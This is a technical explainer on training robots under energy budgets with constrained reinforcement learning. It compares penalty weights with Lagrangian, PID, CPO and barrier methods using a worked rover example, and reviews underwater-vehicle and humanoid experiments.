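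The correct probability of moving from the left also depends on runs that never visit the left. If half of all runs started on the right, a robot on the left could always move. With an ordinary reward, however, the best action in a state depends only on what can happen from that state.

Szepesvári compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who chooses at random, every strategy breaks even on average, including playing rock every time. Random play is still the sensible choice, because an opponent who noticed any other strategy could exploit it. The penalty weight is like an opponent who can exploit the rover's strategy. With the refund, the half-and-half mix scores 5 at any weight, because it uses exactly the energy budget. A higher weight lowers the score if the rover drives far every day, and a lower weight does if it always rests.

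Little randomness is required. With one constraint and a finite number of states, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state. Engineers may still not want any, since it is awkward to explain that a robot chose an action at random. But if randomness is forbidden, checking whether any non-random policy of this kind satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

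*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample to the optimistic reading of the zero-gap theorem, which the same four researchers had proved earlier. In the example, a robot patrols between a base and two outposts. From the base it has to go to one of the outposts, and from an outpost it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each outpost and as much of the rest as possible at the base. If one outpost is a charging dock, the minimum time there is an energy requirement.

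The robot can satisfy the constraint by choosing at random between its two available moves at each step, which puts it in each place a third of the time. Suppose it instead earns 1 point per step at the base, and λ₁ and λ₂ points per step at the two outposts. If both weights are below 1, the robot spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the outposts. If the larger weight is above 1, the robot goes to that outpost and stays there. If both weights equal 1, which is the correct choice, every policy gets the same score, including those that violate the constraint, so the designer still can't determine from the weights what the robot should do.

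The team also proved that every policy that solves the constrained problem is among the best policies for the penalised problem with the right weights, but the reverse need not be true. If the penalised problem with those weights has only one best policy, that policy also solves the constrained problem, and fixed weights are enough. Otherwise, the robot can meet the requirement by switching between policies as its weights change while it works.

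How much this matters depends on the robot. A walking robot that can trade speed for power smoothly may have a unique best gait for each penalty weight. The simulated Minitaur that either ran at full speed or stood still behaved more like the rover. With a learned policy, though, it is hard to tell whether this reflects a real dip in the trade-off curve or training that got stuck.

The zero-duality-gap result also assumes that the robot faces one fixed set of probabilities. A Mars rover's designer may know only a range for how often the wheels slip, and may want a policy that copes with the worst case in that range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a probability is known only to lie between two values. The gap is positive in that example, and becomes zero when the two values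 are the same. In such worst-case problems, even the score from the best penalty weight can differ from the best score achievable under the constraint.

### Limits that a penalty can enforce

In the last row of the rover table, however, a penalty on energy use above the daily limit had the same effect as the limit itself, provided the weight was large enough. Ramirez's team exempts such penalties from its criticism because they are an established way of solving constrained problems.

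A robot that stays within the limit never incurs this penalty, so increasing it cannot make the robot stand still, whereas increasing a penalty on all energy use can.

Gattami (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints*, shows how to build a limit on every step into an ordinary reward, and how large the penalty needs to be. The method requires positive rewards with a known upper bound c. Any step that breaks a limit scores −C instead of its usual reward, where

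C = c·γ/(1 − γ)

C is the most the robot can earn from the next step onwards. If it breaks a limit now, its total is therefore at most zero, which is less than the positive total it would get by always obeying the limits.

To apply this to the rover, we add a point a day to every plan, so that resting, the short drive and the long drive earn 1, 5 and 11. With γ = 0.9, C is 11 × 9 = 99. A day over the limit scores −99, which no later rewards can outweigh, while making the short drive every day is worth 50. The penalty is much larger than this rover needs, because going over the limit brings it no later benefit. The formula also has to cover robots that could earn much more later by breaking a limit once.

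Gattami's result holds only if the robot can obey the limits, and it does not cover safety during training. The robot has to discover the limits by measuring, so it will break some of them while it learns.

A robot can become unable to obey its energy limit well before its battery is flat. A rover that has driven into a dark crater with too little charge to drive out has not failed yet, but no policy can save it. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) analyse problems of this kind using the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which the robot can avoid failure forever. They prove that a large enough finite penalty for failing always makes the best policy both safe from every state in the kernel and optimal for the original, constrained task.

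The theorem covers systems without random events, in which failure is final. The can-collecting robot has random events and is rescued when its battery runs flat, but it shows the same pattern. Its best policy changes from searching on low charge to recharging when the penalty for a flat battery rises from 3 cans to about 6.8. Above that level the battery never runs flat, so penalties of 7 and 7,000 give the same behaviour.

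The designer usually cannot calculate the threshold in advance, because it depends on the rewards, the discounting and how the robot moves. Discounting can make the threshold very high. If the battery runs out 50 steps after the decision that made this unavoidable, then with γ = 0.9 the penalty is discounted to about half a percent of its full size at the time of that decision.

Massiani and his co-authors warn that a very large penalty can discourage exploration and cause numerical problems. They expect the smallest penalty that works to be best in practice.

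A penalty on the excess does not help with an average budget. The rover that alternates between long drives and rest uses more than 300 watt-hours on half its days, so a daily penalty would discourage a policy that the budget allows. The average is taken over many days or many runs, so the reward for a single day cannot depend on whether the average is over budget.

### Should constraints be the default?

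Ramirez and his co-authors argue that a non-negotiable requirement should be written as a constraint rather than a penalty. In non-convex problems, there may be no penalty weight that produces the constrained solution, and even when a good weight exists, finding it takes work.

They give two examples, neither from robotics. In the first, a neural network had to have at least half of its connections removed. A systematic search for the right penalty weight took seven training runs to get within a percentage point of the target, while a constrained method can get there in one. In the second, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the probability at 54% or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then tried the constrained method, using the same 20 numbers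 to set how fast its multiplier adjusts during training, and 15 of them hit the target. Accuracy was 84% with the constraint and 74% with the penalty that met the 70% minimum by the smallest margin.

This comparison slightly favours constraints, since a finer search between two neighbouring weights would probably have found one that worked, as the team acknowledges. It still shows that a badly chosen adjustment speed usually slows training, whereas a badly chosen penalty weight makes the training program solve the wrong problem. The constraint added about 5% to training time in the classifier example and under 2% in the other. The increase is likely to be larger for a robot, whose learner also needs a separate critic for energy.

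Their remaining argument is that a constraint improves accountability, because anyone can check whether a robot meets a stated energy budget, whereas a penalty weight sets no limit to check against.

The paper also answers five objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| A penalty may describe the problem better. | True for preferences, and for quantities with no clear threshold. |
| Penalties fit existing training programs. | Methods with adjustable multipliers keep most of the same program. |
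| A tuned penalty is often good enough. | An acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement. |
| Constrained problems are hard to solve, and training can oscillate or diverge. | A penalty moves the difficulty into choosing the weight. |
| A constraint met in training may fail in use. | So may a requirement handled with a penalty. |

The reply about oscillation is the least convincing. A penalised reward stays the same throughout training, so a team that picks a poor weight still gets a working robot, which it can measure and retrain. A run that keeps alternating between using too much energy and doing nothing may not produce a usable policy. In the angle example, the simplest multiplier method does not settle, and the team had to damp the adjustments to reach the right answer.

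The reply about failures in use is sound, but it raises a concern for both designs. DoubleBee's power model omits the extra current that a stalled wheel draws. A robot trained with that model could satisfy an energy constraint in simulation and break it on the first real step.

### Can one reward express every goal?

This practical question is part of a broader disagreement about the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number. If the hypothesis is true, a constraint is at most a convenience, because some reward function would express the same goal.

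David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton took a position close to this in *Reward is Enough*, which argues that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence. They accept that an agent may have several objectives, but hold that one reward can represent a weighted combination of them. They also prefer the general problem to its special cases, because a solution to it covers them too. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, who wrote a reply, recall Sutton telling them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

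The reply argues, as the rover example illustrates, that for some problems no set of weights leads to the best compromise. A designer can avoid this with a reward that is not a weighted sum, such as one that rewards the task only if the final energy total is under a threshold. But because the total can cross the threshold and come back, for instance when a robot recharges, nobody can tell whether the robot met the threshold until the run ends. The robot therefore receives zero reward at every step except the last, and has to work out which of perhaps thousands of actions earned the final score. If the threshold changes, it has to learn a new policy.

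Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to find exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories of what the robot observes and does, including lotteries over histories. They prove that a single reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences obey five rules:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
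- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories changes the strength of the preference between them only by a discount factor.

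The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard axioms of rational choice, which guarantee a single score for each history. The fifth allows that score to be split into rewards for individual steps, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

An average budget can break two of these rules. Bowling's team shows this with a small two-step problem, but the rover also illustrates it. With an average budget of 300 watt-hours, the designer prefers the short drive to the long drive, because the long drive is over budget. If each drive is mixed equally with rest, the mix with the short drive earns 2 points on average and the mix with the long drive earns 5. Both mixes are within the budget, so the designer now prefers the one with the long drive. Independence forbids this reversal, because both drives were mixed with the same alternative.

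Continuity fails as well. The designer prefers the half-and-half mix of long drives and rest, worth 5 points, to the short drive, worth 4, and prefers the short drive to the long drive. Continuity requires some gamble between the half-and-half mix and the long drive to be exactly as good as the short drive. But any added chance of a long drive takes the average over 300 watt-hours, so every such gamble is unacceptable.

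Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems with such constraints. One could equally conclude that an average budget is an odd requirement, since it lets a mission in which the rover never moves offset one that drains the battery. The designer wants the rover to do science and survive, and a single reward can express that if the rover observes its charge. Such a rover could rest until it has 600 watt-hours and then make the long drive, earning the same 5 points a day without a coin toss.

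Part of the dispute is about what it means for a reward to express a goal. If the reward only has to make the desired policy the best one, a suitable reward exists for every policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The designer can give 1 point for making the short drive and 0 for anything else. This is trivial, because the designer has to know the desired policy before training starts.

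Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a higher standard by requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly. They argue that training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters too. By this standard, a single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. It cannot express "maximise one reward, provided that another reaches a threshold", except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold or none does.

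This standard is stricter than most robot designers need. A penalty that reliably keeps the battery from running flat is useful even if it ranks two bad policies in the wrong order. The standard matters more when training stops early, because the robot may end up with one of those policies.

These results all concern a fixed reward function. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) agree that no fixed reward captures a class of problems that includes constrained ones, but show that a changing reward can. They recast training as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward in response. For an energy budget, the second player raises the penalty per watt-hour when the robot exceeds the budget and lowers it when the robot uses less than the budget.

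## How does a robot learn under an energy budget?

The usual way to train a robot under an energy budget is a *Lagrangian method*, in which the training program adjusts the penalty weight, called the *multiplier*, until the robot meets the budget. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price.

### One round of training

Wang and colleagues trained their underwater vehicles this way, with a budget in watts for average thruster power. Each round of training has five steps:

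1. Run the current policy in many simulated vehicles at once, and record the reward and the power at every time step.
2. Work out each action's *advantage*, which is how much better it turned out than the policy's average from the same state. Every action gets one advantage for reward and a separate one for energy.
3. Change the policy slightly, so that it more often picks actions with a high value of (reward advantage − λ × energy advantage), where λ is the multiplier.
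4. Update the two critics, the networks that predict future reward and future energy use.
5. Compare the average power in these runs with the budget, and adjust the multiplier:

new λ = λ + η × (average power − budget)

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. The program also keeps λ between a minimum and a maximum. The minimum is above zero because a negative λ would reward the vehicle for wasting power.

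Only the extra critic and the last step are new. For the rest, both Wang's team and Huang and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy. The combination is called *PPO-Lagrangian*.

An earlier version, *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018), uses a single critic to predict the reward minus a multiplier, λ, times the constrained quantity, here energy use. That prediction goes out of date whenever λ changes, whereas the predictions of two separate critics can be recombined using the new λ. Tessler's team proved that the method converges if the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. The policy then has time to adapt to each new λ, but the robot may spend many rounds over budget before λ is large enough to affect its behavior.

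The right step size η depends on the units used to measure energy. If a designer switches from units of 100 watt-hours to single watt-hours, the measured excess becomes 100 times larger and the correct multiplier becomes 100 times smaller, so η has to shrink by a factor of 10,000.

### The multiplier on the rover

The example rover has a budget of 300 watt-hours a day, or 3 units of 100 watt-hours. Suppose η is 0.2, the multiplier λ starts at 0, and the rover learns the best plan for the current λ in every round.

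| Round | λ | Long drive (10 − 6λ) | Short drive (4 − 3λ) | Rest | Best plan | Over or under budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | long | +3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 0 | long | +3 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0 | long | +3 |
| 4 | 1.8 | −0.8 | −1.4 | 0 | rest | −3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0 | long | +3 |
| 6 | 1.8 | −0.8 | −1.4 | 0 | rest | −3 |

From round 3 on, the multiplier alternates between 1.2 and 1.8 and the rover alternates between long drives and rest. Averaged over these rounds, it uses 300 watt-hours and earns 5 points a day, which is the best possible result. But if the team stops training and installs the latest policy, the rover will either drive far every day and use twice its budget, or never move.

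With a smaller step size of η = 0.02, the multiplier ends up alternating between 1.62 and 1.68, much closer to the correct value of 1.67, but the rover still switches between the same two plans.

The method works much better on the smooth version of the rover, which can drive any distance and does best with 6 − λ units of energy. With η at 0.2, the rover uses 600 watt-hours in the first round, then 540, 492 and 454, and gradually settles at 300. The team can then stop training and keep the policy. The underwater vehicles seem closer to this case, since Wang's team reports that the multiplier rose early in training, then fell and levelled off.

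### Damping the multiplier

In practice, a policy can't reach the best plan in one round, and the delay causes additional swings. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues saw this with their patrolling robot, which has to divide its time between a base and two outposts. After about 382,000 updates, the multiplier for one outpost passed the level at which the robot should stay there, but the policy took roughly another 8,000 updates to change. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime and overshot.

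*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the swings by comparing the multiplier to a controller such as a thermostat. The ordinary update adds up all past energy use above the budget, which engineers call integral control. This total is at its peak when energy use falls to the budget, so the large multiplier keeps pushing energy use down, below the budget. The total then shrinks, and the multiplier is too small by the time energy use comes back up.

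Their remedy is to add two terms, which makes the multiplier a *PID controller* (proportional, integral, derivative):

λ = K_P × (current excess) + K_I × (total past excess) + K_D × (latest increase in cost)

The proportional term raises the penalty weight λ as soon as the robot goes over budget and lowers it as soon as the robot complies. The derivative term raises λ when energy use is climbing, even if it is still within the limit. The three K values, or gains, set the strength of each term. The program replaces any negative λ with zero.

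The team's mathematics also explains why the two rovers behave differently. The policy and multiplier together act like a weight on a spring, with friction that comes from curvature in the trade-off between reward and energy use. The smooth rover's trade-off is curved because each extra watt-hour adds less reward than the one before. The original rover's trade-off has no curvature, so if training nudges its probability of a long drive up or down a little each round, the probability keeps swinging above and below 50% without settling. A proportional term adds the missing friction, so the rover can settle on the half-and-half mix. The term wouldn't help in the table above, where the rover jumps straight to one plan or the other.

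Stooke's team tested the method on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals while limiting contact with hazards. The proportional term removed most of the swings. A faster integral term did too, but it made the multiplier jump between extremes, and the robots earned less reward.

Later results for PID updates are less encouraging. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary updates, even after a lot of tuning. The gains can also be hard to choose. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports a simulated task in which cutting the derivative gain from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the average cost from 35 to 121. *LOCU* (2026) found that, with several constraints at once, only a narrow range of gains kept costs reasonably steady near their limits. A designer who adopts PID updates to avoid tuning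 a penalty weight may have to tune three gains instead.

### Keeping the multiplier running after training

Calvo-Fullana's team accepts that the policy may never settle, and keeps adjusting the multiplier while the robot works. During training, the program picks multipliers at random and includes them in the state, so the policy learns how to act for any value of the multiplier. After deployment, the robot measures its energy use and updates the multiplier with the usual formula.

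The multiplier then records past overspending. With η at 0.2, the rover's multiplier rises by 0.6 after each long drive and falls by 0.6 after each rest day, and the rover drives whenever the multiplier is below 1.67. The team proved that a robot controlled this way meets its average budget in the long run with probability 1, provided that some policy can keep average energy use below the budget. The reward is at most ηB²/2 below the best possible, where B is the largest amount by which one step can be over or under budget. For the rover, that is 0.2 × 9/2 = 0.9 points a day.

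The budget is met only in the long run, which matters for a battery. If the multiplier starts at 0, the rover makes long drives on its first three days and uses 1,800 watt-hours instead of the budgeted 900. It then alternates between rest and long drives, so it stays 600 to 900 watt-hours over its cumulative budget forever. Its average still approaches 300 watt-hours a day because the same excess is spread over more and more days. Starting the multiplier at 1.8 avoids this problem because the rover rests first, but the designer has to know roughly what the right multiplier is.

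Another option is to save the policies from many rounds and have the robot pick one at random each day, which gives the rover its half-and-half mix. However, the robot has to store all those networks, because averaging the weights of two neural networks doesn't average their behaviour.

### Putting the budget inside each update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply the budget to every policy update instead of adjusting a price between updates. Their method, CPO, looks for the small change to the policy that

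- gives the largest predicted gain in reward,
- keeps predicted energy use within the budget, and
- changes the policy's action probabilities by no more than a set amount, δ.

The last condition defines a *trust region*, within which the predictions should be reliable. CPO does calculate a multiplier, but it recalculates it from scratch in each round, so the multiplier doesn't accumulate past overruns. If the policy is so far over budget that no update within the trust region can fix it, CPO makes a recovery update aimed only at reducing energy use.

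A rover that begins by resting would raise its probability of a long drive a little in each round until it reached 50%, where any further increase would exceed the energy budget. CPO can therefore find the right mix of resting and driving and give the team one usable policy.

The predictions are only approximate, so a policy can still go over. Achiam's team proved a worst-case limit on the excess:

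√(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected energy advantage of the new policy in any state, measured against the old policy. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1,400 times ε, which is far too loose to protect a battery. The team recommends a safety margin, and in its experiments the actual costs stayed close to the limit.

In the same experiments, an ordinary multiplier method kept a four-legged robot roughly within its limit until the robot learned to run, at about round 350. The quantity being limited then jumped, because the multiplier had risen more slowly than the value needed to enforce the limit. Starting with a very high multiplier prevented violations in simpler tasks but could greatly reduce the reward.

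However, CPO is harder to program, and each update takes more computation. Stooke and colleagues note that simple multiplier methods matched or outperformed it in an earlier comparison on Safety Gym.

### Penalties that start before the limit

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* that multipliers respond only after a violation. This is true of a multiplier that starts at zero. Once it has risen, though, it penalizes every watt-hour the robot uses, including those within the budget.

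Their alternative is a *barrier*, a penalty that gets steeper as average energy use approaches the budget. If s is the unused part of the budget, the penalty is

−(1/τ) × log(s)

until s falls to 1/τ². From there on it is a straight line with slope τ, because a pure logarithm would become infinitely steep at the limit. The team also adds a bonus for exploring near the limit, which the following examples leave out.

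With τ = 10, the smooth rover settles at about 297 watt-hours, just inside its budget of 300. With τ = 2, it uses 400 watt-hours, because the penalty never gets steeper than 2 points per unit and a slope of 3 is needed to keep the rover within budget. The designer therefore has to choose a τ above the correct multiplier, though the exact value matters much less than it does for a fixed weight.

A barrier also works for the original rover. With τ = 10, the best policy drives far on 49% of days and rests on the others. A fixed weight can't single out this mix, but a barrier can, because it depends on the policy's average energy use and becomes steeper as that average rises.

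Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the robot a small bonus for staying under the limit, which turns smoothly into a penalty above it. The bonus levels off because a robot that kept earning more for using less energy might never attempt its task. Their theorem requires the penalty factor to be at least as large as the correct multiplier, but a factor that is much too large makes the robot leave energy unused. With a factor of 10 and a bonus that levels off at half a unit of energy times that factor, the smooth rover uses only about 248 of its 300 watt-hours.

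In another approach, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the multiplier afresh from each batch of runs:

λ = β × (c + m − budget)

Here c is the average energy use, and m is a second average that gives more weight to runs with a high reward after the penalty. If every run uses the same energy, c and m are equal, so the penalty rate rises above zero once energy use passes half the budget. The setting β then determines how much energy the robot ends up using. For the smooth rover, the penalty rate and energy use balance at 300 watt-hours if β is 1, at 375 if it is 0.5 and at 240 if it is 2. Yu's team proves that its method can reach the exact optimum, but the β required depends on the correct multiplier, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

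### Saving energy without opposing the task

*Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (Peri, Perincherry and colleagues, 2025) introduces PEGrad, a method designed to save energy only in ways that leave task performance unchanged. The method uses neither an energy budget nor a penalty weight.

A training program improves a neural network by following a *gradient*, a list of numbers for how much to change each weight in the network. PEGrad calculates one gradient for the task, g_R, and another for saving energy, g_E. It then removes the part of g_E that lies along g_R:

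g_E − (g_R·g_E / g_R·g_R) × g_R

The remainder is perpendicular to the task gradient, so a small step along it should leave the task reward unchanged. If the remainder is longer than the task gradient, PEGrad shortens it to the same length. It then adds the remainder to the task gradient and uses the sum to update the policy.

Suppose a network has two weights, with a task gradient of (4, 0) and an energy gradient of (−3, 2). Adding them gives (1, 2) and cancels three quarters of the progress on the task. PEGrad reduces the energy gradient to (0, 2), so the sum is (4, 2).

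PEGrad makes the same correction when the two gradients agree. An energy gradient of (3, 2) also becomes (0, 2), although the removed part would have helped the task. An older method, PCGrad, removes the overlap only when the gradients conflict. Peri's team adapted PCGrad to put the task first and found that the adapted version lost too much reward on several running tasks.

The method needs two critics and a second gradient calculation in each update. It's also only reliable for small steps, since a direction that leaves the reward unchanged over a small step may lower it over a larger one.

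PEGrad suits a robot that wastes energy, for example by tensing its joints for no benefit. But it can't keep a robot within an energy budget. The example rover would drive far every day and use 600 watt-hours, because it can't save any energy without losing science points.

### Minimising energy for a required performance

A designer can also reverse the problem and minimize energy use while requiring a minimum task score. Suppose the rover has to earn an average of at least 4 points a day. Short drives every day would meet that requirement using 300 watt-hours a day, while long drives on 40% of days would earn the same average using 240.

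Bohez and colleagues train robots this way. Their multiplier, λ, applies to the task instead of the energy, so it rises when the robot scores below the target and falls when it scores above. They start it at its maximum, because if it started at zero, the robot would first learn to save energy by standing still. They also divide the combined score by 1 + λ to stop large multipliers from destabilising training, as Stooke's team does for cost limits. CPO is a poor fit for the reversed problem, because its guarantees assume that the first policy already meets the constraint, and an untrained robot can't yet do the task.

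If the target is an average speed, a walking robot can meet it by alternating between sprinting and stopping. To get a steadier speed, Bohez's team trained a network that gives each state its own multiplier. A fixed target may then be impossible to meet in some states, so the target has to vary with the state. For example, a pendulum that still has to swing up can't yet score as well as one that is already balanced. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), multiplier networks also oscillate more than single multipliers and can penalise safe states that are close to dangerous ones.

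The reversed problem suits a robot that has a fixed job and can recharge when it needs to. This formulation sets no limit on energy use, so a rover on soft sand would use as much energy as it needed to earn its 4 points.

### Budgets that no policy can meet

A robot can always meet a budget that covers only motor energy, because it can stand still. Tessler and colleagues make a similar point about limits on average motor torque, which a robot can satisfy by applying no torque. A budget can be impossible to meet if it includes energy the robot can't avoid using or conflicts with another requirement.

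Suppose the rover's heaters use 400 watt-hours a day and the designer sets a total budget of 300. The multiplier soon gets high enough to make the rover rest every day, but the rover is still 100 watt-hours over budget. The multiplier keeps rising by 0.2 per round, and after 100 rounds it is above 20. If the designer then raises the budget to 700, the rover will keep resting for more than 30 rounds while the multiplier falls. Capping the multiplier shortens this delay. CPO has no such build-up, but with an impossible budget it would keep making recovery updates, which ignore the task.

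The robot also can't earn 5 points a day on 200 watt-hours, since 5 points take at least 300. If each requirement has its own multiplier, both multipliers would tend to rise without limit. A multiplier that keeps rising while energy use stays flat is therefore a useful warning sign that the requirements may be impossible to meet.

A robot can also meet a budget that is too small for the job. The multiplier then settles and energy use stays within the budget, so the designer has to check the task score as well. When Wang's team gave a hovering vehicle a tight power budget, its success rate fell from 71% to 56%.

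Noise causes smaller errors. If energy use varies by about 100 watt-hours from run to run, the average of ten runs is typically off by about 32. These errors mostly cancel out in an ordinary multiplier, which adds up measurements from many rounds. But the derivative term of a PID controller counts increases in measured energy use and ignores decreases, so noise alone raises the penalty on energy use. Stooke's team smooths its estimates of the quantity being limited for this reason.

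Even when training goes well, a robot can end slightly over the limit. Tessler's team trained six simulated robots with an average torque limit of 25%, and three finished between 25.2% and 26.7%. A team can guard against this by measuring several saved policies in new runs and keeping the best one that meets the budget.

### Choosing the budget

When the limit comes from a battery, the designer can calculate the budget. Suppose a robot has a 500 watt-hour battery, must keep 20% in reserve and works for four hours. It can draw 100 watts on average. If its computer and sensors use 20 watts, that leaves 80 watts for the motors. A 10% margin for simulator errors reduces the motor budget to 72 watts.

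The fixed loads matter more for some robots than for others. In the underwater study, the onboard computer drew less than 5 watts on average, while the thrusters drew at least 750 watts.

If the robot has no fixed energy limit and the aim is simply to use less, there is no obvious way to calculate a budget. Huang's team started from measured energy use and adjusted the budget for its walking humanoid in steps. This requires repeated training, as does searching for a penalty weight, but each trial has a target in joules.

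A rover's energy budget may also change with the season or as its battery ages. Bohez's team trained a single policy for a range of performance targets by giving it the target as an input. The same approach should work for energy budgets and would let operators lower the limit in winter without retraining the robot.

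## Do constraints save more energy than penalties in experiments?

Two teams each compared an energy penalty with an energy budget, and in both studies the robots trained with a budget used less energy. Wang and colleagues tested simulated underwater vehicles, and Huang and colleagues tested a small humanoid in simulation and on real hardware. It is less clear whether the constraint itself caused the savings. In the underwater study, the penalty and the budget applied to different quantities. In the humanoid study, a fixed penalty on average energy above the budget saved about as much energy as an adjustable multiplier.

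### Underwater vehicles

The June 2026 underwater study simulated three vehicles: the six-thruster BlueROV, the eight-thruster BlueROV-Heavy, and a hybrid with tilting propellers that can both fly and dive. The four tasks were hovering at a set point and following a figure of eight, a circle and a spiral. For each of the twelve combinations of vehicle and task, the team trained one policy with no energy term, one with a bonus for small thruster commands (in effect, a penalty on large ones), and one with a limit on average power. All three policies had the same task reward, network and amount of training.

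The policy with the power limit drew the least power in all twelve tests. It used 14% to 65% less than the policy with no energy term, and 15% to 63% less than the one with the bonus. The bonus was unreliable, and in six of the twelve tests it increased power use, by as much as 17%. This table gives the average thruster power over the four tasks:

| Vehicle | No energy term | Bonus for small commands | Power limit |
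|---|---|---|---|
| BlueROV | 2,162 W | 2,074 W | 1,651 W |
| BlueROV-Heavy | 1,884 W | 2,067 W | 1,479 W |
| Hybrid | 2,169 W | 2,115 W | 929 W |

Most vehicles did their tasks about as well with the limit as without it, and a few did better. The BlueROV's success rate on the figure of eight rose from 71% to 92%. The clear exception was the hybrid's hovering task, where the limit cut power from 1,908 to 751 watts but also cut the success rate from 71% to 56%. Wang's team explains that the tight limit ruled out the strong corrections that the policy without the limit used to hold its position.

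Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the consequences of failure. If the vehicle can try again, and failed attempts last as long as successful ones, the limited policy uses half as much energy per success. If failure means drifting into the structure it is inspecting, the extra power may be worth using. The bonus had no such advantage in this test, where the policy trained with it used 2,029 watts and succeeded 18% of the time.

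### What the underwater penalty measured

The power limit applied to electrical power, which the simulator calculates from a curve fitted to the thruster's data sheet. The bonus applied to the size of the commands:

w × exp(−‖a‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the magnitude of the vector of thruster commands. With this formula, the bonus rises least where the vehicle could save the most power. Suppose the policy reduces all six thrusters of a BlueROV from full command to 90%. If thrust is proportional to the command, power falls by about 15% of its maximum, and the bonus rises by 0.024w. Reducing the thrusters from 10% to zero saves only 2.5% of maximum power, but the bonus rises by 0.217w, nine times as much. The bonus is also the same for forward and reverse commands, although a thruster uses more power in reverse.

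The experiment therefore compared a penalty on a poor proxy for energy with a constraint on power itself. Wang and colleagues say the bonus did poorly because of this mismatch and because a single fixed weight can't suit every vehicle and task. We can't tell from their data how much each factor mattered. They accept that a constraint changes how the designer selects a trade-off between task performance and power, but doesn't make new trade-offs possible. A well-chosen penalty on watts might have saved just as much.

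The paper omits several details that would help settle this. It doesn't give the weight on the bonus or report whether the team tried others. It also doesn't list the power budgets, so readers can't check whether the vehicles met them, even though the method's main claimed advantage is that a designer can choose the power level in advance. With the limit, the hybrid's average power ranged from 751 to 1,092 watts across the four tasks, so either its budget differed between tasks or it didn't always end up at its budget.

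The team evaluated each policy over ten episodes and doesn't say how many times it repeated the training. Some of the success rates, such as 71%, can't come from ten episodes that each count as one pass or fail, and the team doesn't explain how it counted successes. Small differences between policies may therefore be due to chance, but the overall ranking is very unlikely to be. If the three designs were equally good, the power limit would come out lowest in all twelve tests about twice in a million tries.

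### A walking humanoid

Huang and colleagues avoided the mismatch by applying both the penalty and the budget to the same quantity, the mechanical power of the robot's leg motors. They trained BRUCE, a humanoid that is 70 cm tall and weighs 4.8 kg. They tried nine penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 and averaged the results over ten training runs with different random seeds. The robot kept using too much energy when the penalty weight was small, and it became unstable and often fell when the weight was large.

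To choose a budget, the team measured an ordinary policy, which used about 100 joules in a 24-second episode at a walking speed of 0.1 metres per second. It then tried budgets of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and chose 60, an average of 2.5 watts. The robot met this budget and rarely fell. A finer search could lower the budget to about 50 joules.

The team then compared the policies on the physical robot, along with a conventional controller that plans its steps using a model of the robot's dynamics:

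| Controller | Speed | Motor power |
|---|---|---|
| energy budget | 0.122 m/s | 1.75 W |
| energy penalty | 0.126 m/s | 3.91 W |
| conventional | 0.124 m/s | 9.12 W |

On the robot, the policy with the budget used 55% less power than the one with the penalty. In the simulator used for training, at a target speed of 0.1 metres per second, the saving was 30%. The hardware figures are less certain, because power varied a lot between runs and the team selected runs with similar speeds from a larger set. The team also doesn't say which of the nine penalty weights it used on the robot. If that weight was low, the comparison overstates the budget's advantage.

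The two designs also differed in ways unrelated to the energy limit. Huang's team added a second constraint, with its own multiplier, to make the walk symmetrical, while the penalised policy had a fixed weight of 0.1 for symmetry. The constrained learner also discounted future energy use much more steeply than future reward. Its discount factor for energy was 0.90 per step, so energy used a tenth of a second later counted for about a third as much. The reward's factor was 0.994, so the same drop took nearly two seconds. An energy penalty inside the reward would normally be discounted at the reward's slower rate.

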